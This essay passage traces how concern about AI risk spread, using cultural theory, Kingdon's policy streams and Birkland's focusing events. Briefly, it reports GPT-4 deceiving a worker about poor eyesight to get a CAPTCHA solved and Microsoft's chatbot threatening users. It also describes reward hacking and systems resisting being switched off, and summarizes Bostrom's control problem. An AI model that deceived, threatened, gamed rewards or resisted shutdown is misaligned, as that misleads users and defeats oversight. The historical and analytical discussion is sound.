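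The theory also has difficulty explaining why some groups did not take up AI risk. The environmental and peace groups of the 1970s and 1980s fit Douglas and Wildavsky's idea of a sect much better than the groups that did, so a machine takeover should have appealed to them. It was a vast, hidden danger that they could have blamed on the Pentagon, which paid for most American AI research. Yet none of the well-known groups made it a major cause.

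James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, offers another explanation in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom coedited. He notes that most tests of cultural theory concern fairly ordinary risks, such as handguns and cellphone radiation. He argues that threats to the whole species bring out millennialism, the expectation that a perfect world will replace this one after its destruction. This explanation fits the Extropians better, because they hoped that the same machine some of them feared would bring paradise. But it applies equally to those who expected only paradise, so it can't explain why some worried and others didn't.

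### How much outlook explains

A few worried individualists would be a serious problem for the theory if a person's way of life largely determined what they feared. Researchers have tested this link with a questionnaire that Karl Dake developed with Wildavsky. People say whether they agree that, for example, those with more ability should earn more, and then rate a list of risks or social problems. The usual measure is the share of variance in the ratings that a person's outlook explains, from 0 percent if it doesn't help predict them to 100 percent if it predicts them exactly.

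Dake's results were promising, but Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, points out that Dake tested each outlook separately and left out hazards that did not correlate significantly with any outlook. Sjöberg repeated the work in the United States with Dake's American questions, since the weak results in Europe might have come from adapting the questions. Marris and colleagues surveyed people in England, and Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, used a representative French sample.

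| Survey | Respondents | Variance explained by outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, mainly European surveys, as Sjöberg summarizes them | Various | About 5% |
| Sjöberg | 141 members of a church organization in Fresno, California | 9.3% for social concerns, 3.4% for risk ratings |
| Marris and colleagues | 201 people in Norfolk | At most 14% |
| Brenot and colleagues | 1,022 people in France | At most 6% |

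Sjöberg's figures are averages over many items, while the English and French figures are maximums, so the typical result in those surveys was lower still. In Fresno, outlook best explained concern about poverty and racial injustice, and was only average at explaining concern about technology. Other factors, namely trust in officials, general dissatisfaction and, above all, a tendency to give high ratings to everything, together explained 48 percent of the variance in risk ratings. Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory "simply is wrong".

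In *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions*, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998) found some support for the theory. Each outlook was associated with concern about the kinds of danger the theory predicts, although the correlations were very low. Only 32 percent of the 129 Norwich residents fitted clearly into one of the four types, and the researchers suggest treating the types as extremes. In Norfolk, people's judgments about a risk itself, such as whether they had any control over it, explained up to half the variance in perceived risk, partly because such questions are much closer to asking how risky something is.

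Brenot and colleagues argue that these surveys test the questionnaire rather than the theory, because they measure isolated individuals while the theory is about social relations. This is a fair defense, especially of the argument about sects, but it leaves that argument with little support beyond anecdotes.

Some evidence supports the claim that individualists see less risk. *Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World* used a survey of 150,000 people in 142 countries and found that people in more individualistic countries perceived lower risk, after allowing for their personal experiences. The study compares national cultures, not the four ways of life, but its finding agrees with Wildavsky's expectation and makes the worried Extropians look like exceptions.

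### Outlook and worry about AI

Surveys about AI have given mixed results. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in April and May 2021, before ChatGPT. They found that individualism and egalitarianism, measured with scales derived from cultural theory, were important influences on attitudes toward AI, as were general aversion to risk and skepticism about technology. They asked about AI in general and six uses, including policing, medical diagnosis and weapons, so the study provides little evidence about attitudes toward loss of control.

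Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community Driving Safety Concerns*, sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers about AI. The most worried group, "Extreme Alarm", made up 29 percent of the sample. People who worried more about AI also thought speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers were worse where they lived, which the researchers treat as support for cultural theory.

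It is better evidence for Sjöberg's view that some people rate every risk highly. Wildavsky argued that the same person fears some dangers and dismisses others, so someone alarmed by pollution may be relaxed about a foreign attack. Rafe and colleagues also used political ideology and demographic data instead of grid and group scales. They cite earlier surveys in which American conservatives were more concerned about AI than liberals, which fits poorly with a theory that expects supporters of markets and hierarchy to welcome technology.

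Party politics may not matter much yet. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", though trust in scientists differed by party. But *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow political divisions.

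Concern about AI has spread widely. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). Today's surveys of the general public are therefore weak evidence about the few people who took up the risk around 2000.

### The people who expected the technology

A simpler explanation is that the people who worried early were those who expected superintelligence. Few people will spend years on controlling a machine they consider impossible or centuries away. In the 1990s, many of those who expected it within their lifetimes were transhumanists, who expected it partly because they wanted it. This explains why individualists worried about the technology, since wanting it led them to think about it in the first place. Most of them also had no academic career to damage by discussing it.

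The explanation also fits what happened later, when progress in AI sped up and many computer scientists began to worry without having to join a small voluntary group first.

People who hoped for a posthuman civilization also had more to lose from a badly designed machine than people who had never imagined such a civilization. In the interview *TESCREALism* (Torres and Sirius), the philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist who now criticizes the movement, recalls thinking that the technologies were inevitable, so the best course was to join the transhumanists and help the project turn out well. Torres adds that existential risk originally meant anything that might prevent a posthuman civilization. This is close to cultural theory's broad claim that people fear what threatens their preferred way of life, except that this way of life was still in the future.

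Expecting superintelligence was not enough to make someone worry about it. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected it and trusted it to work out what was right. By 2003 his forecast and social circle were much the same, but he no longer believed that an intelligent machine would also be moral.

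## Policy entrepreneurs and the joining of problem, solution and politics

By 2003 Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried about superintelligence, but more than ten years passed before many computer scientists treated it as something to work on. During those years, a few people founded institutes, raised money and looked for research that others would agree to do. The political scientist John Kingdon called people who do this for a cause policy entrepreneurs, and in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he explained why governments so often act only when there is a policy entrepreneur.

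### Kingdon's three streams

In the late 1970s Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington, mostly about health and transportation. He concluded that governments rarely notice a problem, work out the possible solutions and choose the best. Three things go on separately, and he called them streams:

1. Problems. Officials could attend to a long list of bad conditions but take only a few seriously. A statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing program may draw their attention to one.
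2. Policies. Researchers, civil servants and interest groups develop proposals over many years, often for some other purpose. They try them out on colleagues and drop or change the parts that colleagues dislike.
3. Politics. Elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups affect what officials are willing to do.

A change in the problems or the politics can open a policy window, a short period in which a solution can be joined to both. Attention usually moves on before anyone could develop a proposal from scratch, so the people who succeed tend to have one ready. A policy entrepreneur puts time, money or reputation into preparing a solution, and then into persuading officials that it fits the problem they have just noticed.

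One of Kingdon's cases was the health maintenance organization, or HMO, which cares for its members in return for a fixed payment. Such prepaid plans had existed for decades. By 1970 the cost of Medicare and Medicaid was rising fast, and the Nixon administration wanted a health proposal to compete with the Democrats'. Paul Ellwood, a doctor from Minnesota, gave prepaid care its new name and presented it as a way to control costs to administration officials who had just started looking for one. Congress passed the HMO Act in 1973.

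Proposals also have to pass scrutiny by specialists. Cairney and Zahariadis list Kingdon's tests: whether a proposal would work, whether it fits the specialists' values, whether its cost is tolerable, and whether the public and elected politicians are likely to accept it. They add that officials may give a problem lasting attention only if they know a solution exists. McCarthy set aside the control of intelligent machines in 1973 for much the same reason.

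### The odds of a chance meeting

A small calculation shows how much an entrepreneur could matter. Suppose each stream is favorable in one year out of ten, independently of the others. The probability that all three are favorable in the same year is

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1000},$$

or about once in a thousand years. Now suppose that somebody keeps two of them ready, for example by maintaining a workable proposal and a group of willing supporters. Only the remaining stream is left to chance, so the probability rises to one in ten. Over the 16 years from 2000 to 2015, the chance of at least one meeting would be about 2 percent without the entrepreneur and 81 percent with one.

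The figures are invented, and the streams are probably not independent in the case of AI. Faster progress makes the danger seem closer, and it also brings money and confidence into the field. If the problem and politics streams always rose together, all three streams would meet by chance about once in a hundred years. An entrepreneur who kept a solution ready would then make a meeting ten times as likely, rather than a hundred times. The more the streams share a cause, the less credit the entrepreneur deserves.

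### Translating the theory for a science

Kingdon's terms have rough equivalents in a scientific field, but each of them strains somewhere.

| In government | In a scientific field | Where the translation strains |
|---|---|---|
| A problem that officials notice | A danger, or a result that accepted theory can't explain | A machine that doesn't exist yet produces no statistics |
| A proposal they could adopt | A research agenda that a graduate student could start on | Research can occupy people without removing the danger |
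| Public mood, elections, interest groups | The field's confidence, funders and job market | Confidence can make researchers more worried or more dismissive |

The second row is the most awkward because a scientific field can recognize a danger while admitting that nobody knows how to prevent it. In that case, the field adopts a question and some methods for studying it. When Congress adopts a solution, by contrast, its supporters at least hope it will fix the problem.

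Policy windows also work differently in science. Governments have budgets and elections on a fixed timetable, so an entrepreneur can plan for them. Scientific conferences have dates too, but none forced computer scientists to decide whether machines might escape human control, so anyone who wanted that discussion had to arrange it.

### Attention without a workable solution

In the spring of 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, got attention with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for *Wired*. It warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, all of which might produce things that copy themselves (Joy, 2000). Joy wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine when he worked on software, but he changed his mind when he learned that computers might match the brain's processing power in about 30 years. An intelligent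 robot seemed possible by 2030, and from there he thought it "only a small step to a robot species" that could make improved copies of itself.

Joy was well placed to raise the subject. Markoff (2000) reported the essay on March 13, as the magazine went on sale, and called Joy "an unlikely prophet" from an industry known for its optimism. The Nasdaq had reached its dot-com peak one trading day earlier, so Joy was asking the industry for restraint just before the crash gave it other problems to deal with.

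Joy's solution was relinquishment, by which he meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was a 1946 American report proposing that nations hand dangerous nuclear work over to an international agency. A version of it, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations, which never adopted it. Joy also pointed out that governments had developed nuclear weapons, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit. This difference made relinquishment harder to apply than the Baruch Plan.

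Max More, the founder of the Extropians, replied within two months. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) he called relinquishment unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring what others had written about future technologies. The accusation was unfair, since Joy discussed Moravec, Kurzweil and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler at length. More's objection to relinquishment was stronger, because computer scientists who agreed with Joy had nothing new to work on and could only stop. Joy founded no organization to promote the idea, and in 2005 he joined a venture capital firm.

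### An institute that changed its problem

In July 2000, four months after Joy's essay, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur. Yudkowsky was 20 and had no university degree. The institute's purpose was to build a machine that could improve itself and so bring the singularity closer. One of its early projects was Flare, a language for programming such a machine, but the institute soon abandoned it.

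Yudkowsky originally saw superintelligence as a solution to almost everything, including disease and poverty. By the time he stopped trusting it to be moral of its own accord, the institute, its donors and its readers were already in place, and they now had a different problem. This partly matches Kingdon's view that people often have a solution before they find a problem for it. The difference is that here the original solution became the danger, so the institute had to develop a second one, which it called "Friendly AI".

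Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presented it as an alternative to Joy's. They thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because AI offered such large benefits and such an advantage to whoever built it. They proposed instead to develop AI whose good intentions would survive its own improvements, and their reasoning went roughly like this:

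1. Nobody can prove that a machine's actions will turn out well, but it may be possible to prove what the machine is trying to do. Inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue can't show that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but it could show that it looks for winning positions and not losing ones.
2. As Bostrom had argued in 2003, a machine with good goals should want to keep them. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people.
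3. The difficulty is therefore in choosing the initial goals. Human values are too complicated to write down as a list, so the machine may have to learn them by studying people.
4. Those values should also be able to improve. An AI with the fixed morality of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

The same paper suggested research for others to take up, including theoretical work on machines that rewrite themselves and economic models of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the institute was too small to do all of this work and that they hoped to "get the ball rolling", which is what policy entrepreneurs try to do.

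But the agenda was hard for ordinary computer scientists to join. No existing program rewrote itself in the way that mattered, so the work consisted of proofs about idealized machines. The Deep Blue example also depends on somebody being able to read a program's goal in its code, which nobody can easily do with the neural networks that came to dominate AI in the next few years.

### Oxford, Bostrom's book and Tallinn

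Unlike the Singularity Institute, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was part of a university. It opened in 2005 within a new Oxford school that James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing, had paid for, and it studied threats to human survival in general. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* for Oxford University Press, which included Yudkowsky's chapter on AI alongside chapters on asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Kingdon used the term "softening up" for the years advocates spend getting specialists used to an idea before asking anyone to act on it, and an academic book did this better than a mailing list could.

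Bostrom began another book on existential risks, but its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), which is mostly about what he called the control problem. He divided the possible methods of control into those that limit what a machine can do, such as isolating it from the outside world or shutting it down automatically if it shows signs of danger, and those that shape its goals. He found serious weaknesses in nearly all of them, and argued that people needed to solve the problem before the first superintelligence existed because they might not get a second try. The book gave readers in computing a clear account of the danger and a reason to start early, but less help in deciding what experiments to run.

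Jaan Tallinn supplied connections as well as money. After reading Yudkowsky's posts in 2009, he met him and started giving to organizations in the field. He was an early investor in DeepMind, so he knew people who were trying to build general AI. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Martin Rees, the astronomer who had once placed Vinge near the visionary fringe. In 2014 he and the physicist Max Tegmark were among the five founders of the Future of Life Institute in Boston.

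*Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, describes three functions of policy entrepreneurs. They find an unmet need and a solution for it, risk their money or reputation, and assemble people who will work for the solution. No single person did all of this for AI risk. Bostrom explained the need, Tallinn took much of the early financial risk, and Tegmark and the others in Boston assembled the people. Computer scientists had to provide most of the solution.

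### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held its first large meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015, without journalists. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Vinge and Musk attended, as did Hassabis and Legg of DeepMind. So did Bart Selman and Tom Mitchell, who had been on the skeptical AAAI panel of 2009.

Shortly afterward the institute published its open letter, which doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. It asks for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and refers readers to a list of research priorities by Stuart Russell, the philosopher Daniel Dewey and Tegmark. The list sorts the technical work into four questions:

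- Verification: did the designers build the system correctly?
- Validity: did they build the right system, so that meeting its specification doesn't have bad effects?
- Security: can it withstand deliberate attack?
- Control: if it turns out to be wrong, can people still correct it?

Engineers already knew the first three from aircraft and software, and the fourth was Wiener's question about the off switch. The list also covered an intelligence explosion, in moderate terms. The letter's main strength was that someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could sign it without embarrassment.

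On January 15 Musk announced a gift of $10 million for research of this kind. The institute invited proposals, received nearly 300, and that July awarded about $7 million, including $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy, to 37 projects. The sum was small, but a professor could now apply for a competitive grant to study AI safety and list it on a résumé like any other grant. The problem, some work to do on it and the money to fund that work were now available together, thirty-eight years after Michie's last known attempts to organize his colleagues.

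### Research problems that people could start on

The research agenda became much more practical in June 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They used a cleaning robot to explain five ways in which a system could cause an accident:

1. Side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
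2. Reward hacking. If its reward depends on not seeing any mess, it can cover the mess up.
3. Scalable oversight. Its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn what the owner wants from occasional feedback.
4. Safe exploration. It should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
5. Distributional shift. What it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

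"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviewed earlier work on each problem it covered and suggested experiments on existing systems. It acknowledged the more extreme scenarios that Bostrom had discussed, but argued that it was more productive to discuss accidents as practical problems with machine learning.

Kingdon's tests show why this agenda spread further than its predecessors. The ratings in the table are rough judgments.

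| Test | Relinquishment, 2000 | Friendly AI, 2010 | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it work? | Hard to enforce | Unknown, and hard to test | Each problem allows experiments, but solving all five may not be enough |
| Does it fit researchers' values? | No, it asks them to stop | Partly, since it implies that ordinary AI research is dangerous | Yes, they already want reliable systems |
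| What does it cost? | Whole industries | A few salaries | A few student projects to start with |
| Who would pay? | Nobody obvious | A few private donors | Companies, universities and foundations |

The proposals became easier to accept as they required less of people. Kingdon expected this, since specialists usually modify an idea until it suits them. But the weaker proposals also gave less assurance against the danger. Relinquishment would have prevented a machine takeover if every country had complied, whereas building a robot that never breaks a vase is little help in predicting whether a much more capable system would resist being switched off. Safety researchers reply that methods developed on small versions of the problem may work on large ones. That is plausible for reward hacking, which appears in both weak and strong systems, but less certain for behavior that only very capable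 systems could show.

By this time the streams were not independent. Christiano and Steinhardt had both been in Puerto Rico, and by 2017 Christiano and Amodei were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy while it was becoming the field's largest funder. In Washington, many different people develop proposals and control money, but in a field this small the same few people sometimes did both. This made the streams easier to join, and it makes it harder to say that anyone "joined" them.

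### What reached Washington

The field's acceptance of some safety research had little effect on the US government's agenda. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff applied Kingdon's framework to 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the government had identified as key to its AI strategy. He read about 2,300 pages and labeled paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and arguments they mentioned.

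Nearly 96 percent of the mentions of focusing events were of "traditional" events, such as economic adoption, military rivalry and technical advances. Forty documents mentioned a traditional event, and only 10 mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. The problem raised most often was the risk of failing to realize AI's benefits. The four most common solutions, making up 53 percent of the total, were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, better access to data, and a more skilled workforce.

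Schiff counted experts' expressions of concern as traditional events, so the 96 percent doesn't measure how little the documents said about loss of control. He reports separately that the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which the press had covered heavily, were "hardly present".

Ethics came up in 57 documents but was the leading theme in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Agencies often mentioned ethics in their opening statements and then proposed little, or treated public trust as a way to get people to use AI. Schiff suggests two explanations from Kingdon's tests. Officials could imagine technical fixes for problems such as privacy, but the Commerce Department wrote in 2019 that it wasn't clear whether there was enough science to write ethical considerations into standards. Other proposals, such as strict precautionary regulation, probably went beyond what policymakers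 would tolerate.

These explanations are sensible, but the documents can't confirm them. Schiff labeled only the text, and he studied executive agencies, which may cite different things from members of Congress. The period also ends two years before ChatGPT. Still, the study is useful evidence against the idea that the 2015 meeting opened a single window for AI risk everywhere. It opened one in computer science, where the organizers had a research agenda to offer, but they had little to offer an official who wanted a regulation.

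### How well the theory has been tested

Kingdon's framework is widely cited, but most of its users borrow only the vocabulary. In a 2024 guide, DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the main handbook chapters on the framework. Only 334 of the abstracts, about one in ten, mentioned applying or testing it. An earlier review of more than 300 applications found that researchers used the same terms without agreeing on their meaning. Cairney and Zahariadis say that few newer studies stay faithful to the original concepts.

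The 2024 guide tries to fix this with a shared set of hypotheses and advice on how to measure each part. A researcher would have to specify in advance, for example, what counts as a favorable public mood, which should make it possible to find cases where the theory is wrong. For now the theory has much more support as a way to organize past events than as a way to predict future ones, and the account of AI risk given here was written after the events. Nobody in 2000 predicted in writing that computer scientists would take up the risk once somebody had a list of experiments to offer.

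A related weakness is that researchers usually start with a policy that changed and look for the energetic person behind it, so they overlook equally energetic people whose proposals failed. Petridou and colleagues note that scholars often use individual action to explain whatever larger causes cannot. Arnold and colleagues (2023), in *Finding, distinguishing, and understanding overlooked policy entrepreneurs*, tried a better method on the dispute over gas drilling in Pennsylvania. They searched local news coverage for candidates, by computer and by hand, and then surveyed them. *Theoretical Advances in the Scholarship of Policy Entrepreneurship* (2025), the introduction to a journal symposium, also calls for more rigorous ways to identify entrepreneurs and for measuring entrepreneurship by degree instead of as a yes or no.

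Nobody appears to have listed the failed attempts to organize action on AI risk, but a few are known. Good proposed an association in 1970, Michie spent years trying to reconvene his colleagues, Joy wrote a famous essay and Hibbard campaigned for regulation. Michie's case is the most instructive, because he had better standing among AI researchers than Tallinn or Bostrom and was at least as persistent. If personal qualities were the main cause of success, he should have succeeded. He had no research agenda to offer, which was partly within his control. He was also working when British support for AI was shrinking and AI systems were unimpressive, whereas the organizers of the 2015 meeting worked during a boom they had done little to create.

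## AI milestones as focusing events

The boom that helped those organizers included several public successes, in which computers beat champions at games or did things that had seemed to need a human mind. People worried about AI sometimes hope that a striking event will persuade others. Political scientists have a theory about such events, but they developed it for disasters like earthquakes and oil spills.

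### Birkland's definition

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland kept only the first, because researchers can say when and where a disaster happened. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper that Birkland coauthored, restate his 1997 definition, which has five parts:

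1. The event is sudden.
2. It is relatively rare.
3. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm.
4. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community.
5. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

A focusing event becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. This matters because officials and companies usually know about a problem before the public does, which gives them time to decide how to present it. Birkland called these events "potential" focusing events, since nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get. He looked for effects over the two years after each event.

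One of his cases was the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had failed for years to agree on an oil spill law before it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. According to Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees much more often after the spill and named particular spills, while oil companies appeared less often and talked about spills in general.

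The environmental groups were ready to use the event. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared oil spills with earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents, and found that events had much less effect where no such group existed. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to ask for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes often did more damage, but there was no comparable group of advocates, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

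### Can a harmless success count?

The third part of the definition includes events that hurt nobody but reveal a danger. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. The nuclear industry was therefore willing to talk about it in Congress, and argued that the plant's safety systems had worked. When nobody gets hurt, each side has more freedom to interpret the event.

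A computer's win at chess is harder to classify as a focusing event, because nothing has gone wrong. It reveals a danger only to people who already believe that more capable machines will be harder to control. Birkland also excludes gradual technological changes and events that interested parties can plan for their own advantage. By that standard, none of the famous AI milestones qualifies, because companies or contest organizers staged all of them.

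Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) use the term more loosely in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, counting a product launch as a focusing event if it gets the public arguing about a technology. Kingdon's idea of a symbol may fit AI milestones best. His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medical technology. He thought symbols reinforce something people already vaguely sense, so a milestone should have the most effect on people who were already uneasy about AI.

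Evidence can also build up without any single event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm unfolded over months. They add that focusing events and gradually accumulating evidence are not sharply distinct. When case counts rise fast enough, as in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, they can push a problem onto the agenda much as a disaster does. AI has both kinds of evidence, since researchers follow test scores from year to year and the public mostly hears about occasional triumphs.

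### Deep Blue and Watson

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. *Newsweek* had announced the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Few events in computing had received so much publicity, but the match led to no research program or organization concerned with AI risk. The Singularity Institute opened three years later for other reasons.

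Birkland's theory suggests that the match had little effect because nobody was organized to use it. In 1997 the people who might have done so were mostly subscribers to the Extropians' mailing list. The match also gave computer scientists little reason to change their minds. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, and it could only play chess. It had already won a game against Kasparov in 1996, so the result wasn't a great surprise. McCarthy complained in *Science* that June that researchers had pursued winning at the expense of understanding, as if geneticists had spent decades breeding fruit flies for racing.

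Watson, another IBM machine, helps separate these explanations. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the most successful champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Jennings joked in his last answer that he welcomed "our new computer overlords". Watson had a wider range than Deep Blue because it had to interpret clues in ordinary English on almost any subject. By then the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute existed and Tallinn was giving money, but there is little sign that Watson drew computer scientists to either institute.

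So having a group was not enough. This doesn't refute Birkland, because his earthquake scientists had something specific to ask for, while the AI-risk groups of 2011 did not yet have practical research to offer.

### The milestone the public missed

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in an annual contest for programs that label photographs. Each program could make five guesses per picture. The Toronto network missed the right label on about 16 percent of the pictures, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. Few people outside the field noticed, but within a few years most researchers in computer vision had switched to neural networks. By 2015 the winning program's error rate was below 4 percent.

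The best evidence of how AI milestones changed researchers' opinions is in the slides for Selman's 2015 talk. He attributed the change since the 2009 AAAI panel to a series of events, mainly that machines had started to see and hear after more than 50 years of research. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning that relied on a description of the surroundings, which no system could reliably supply. Selman said that even Stanley, the Stanford car that won a 2005 race for driverless vehicles, drove "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to the methods they already had.

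This explains why labeling photographs mattered more than beating Kasparov. Deep Blue had solved one problem, whereas the neural networks removed an obstacle that had held back much of the field. Many researchers had given up on neural networks, and Selman said nobody had predicted the advance. He pointed out that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and had mainly needed far more computing power and data. That was unsettling, because more computing power might bring another such advance. Selman mentioned Watson only as an example of what a large engineering team could achieve.

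Selman's account is useful because he had sat on the skeptical panel and was describing a recent change. But he gave no figures for the "good fraction" of researchers who had changed their minds, and he said there was no consensus about what to do. He suggested adding safeguards to AI systems, including separate programs to monitor them while they run.

David Krueger, who entered the field because of the 2012 result, recalled in 2026, however, that reporters wanted the opinions of Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known researchers on neural networks, and that all three played down the risk. Researchers around Krueger dismissed Stuart Russell's warnings because they associated Russell with an older kind of AI. Andrew Ng, who had been on the 2009 panel, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars.

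Both accounts may be right. Selman had spent his career on reasoning and search, and researchers in those areas had just been given the part they lacked. The people who supplied it were enjoying their first great success and, in Krueger's view, did not want to spoil it. Krueger was recalling years he had spent trying to persuade his colleagues, so his account may make them sound more dismissive than they were.

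### AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's approach. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a win over a top player was about ten years away. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators because hardly any professional would have considered it. *Warning Shots Risk in the Age of Epistemological Collapse* lists that move and the release of ChatGPT among the moments when people could clearly see that AI had advanced and take stock together.

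This time some groups had something to offer, since the Future of Life Institute's 37 research projects were already under way. If Birkland's theory carries over to AI, the match should have visibly increased concern. But the open letter and the grants had come a year earlier, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out three months after the match but grew out of earlier work and contacts. In the most obvious official response, South Korea, where the match took place, promised roughly $860 million for developing AI.

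Krueger remembers 2016 as the year when other researchers became polite. When he told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that this was interesting and describe their own work on some other topic. He credits the change to *Concrete Problems* and to the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine learning conference, and does not mention AlphaGo.

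### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the statement on extinction

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. These systems could write programs, answer exam questions and discuss almost any subject. Anyone could try ChatGPT, so people did not have to rely on reporters to learn what it could do. This was close to Kingdon's third kind of focusing event, personal experience, except that millions of people had the experience at about the same time.

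In February 2023 Microsoft's new chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, threatened some of its users. During safety tests, GPT-4 told a human worker that it had poor eyesight and got the worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Nobody suffered serious harm, but these incidents came closer to revealing a danger than a game of Go did.

Hinton's change of mind was the most striking. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks, and told *The New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital system can learn different things and share them instantly, which people can't do.

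Geoffrey Hinton had changed his mind mostly about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that he expected it no earlier than 2070, and that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He already believed much of the argument for concern, but the danger had seemed too remote to affect what he worked on. Yoshua Bengio also revised his forecast, telling a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and now thought it might be a few years away.

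The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause within about a week of GPT-4's release. On May 30, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit only about a year old, published the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, with Hinton and Bengio as the first signatories. Both organizations already knew many researchers who might sign, which fits Birkland's account of groups that are ready when an event comes. Governments took up the subject within months.

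ChatGPT did not persuade everyone. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, did not sign. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, including those of Hinton (10 to 20 percent), Bengio (20 percent) and LeCun (below 0.01 percent). The figures are not strictly comparable, because people define the catastrophe differently. But a gap that large between three researchers with such similar expertise can't be explained by what they saw ChatGPT do.

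The table compares the five milestones. The entries are rough judgments made with hindsight.

| Milestone | Wide publicity | Surprised experts | Group with workable research to offer | Change in researchers' views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Yes | Hardly | No | None visible |
| Watson, 2011 | Yes | Somewhat | No | Little |
| Image recognition, 2012 | No | Yes | Not until 2015 | Many expected faster progress by 2015 |
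| AlphaGo, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard to separate from changes already under way |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Earlier forecasts and public warnings |

Surprise among experts predicts the last column better than publicity, which predicts it badly. This makes sense if the question is when a scientific field changes its mind. Birkland studied Congress, whose members depend on news coverage and constituents much more than computer scientists do. Five cases are too few to show that a ready group has an independent effect, because such a group was always present after 2015.

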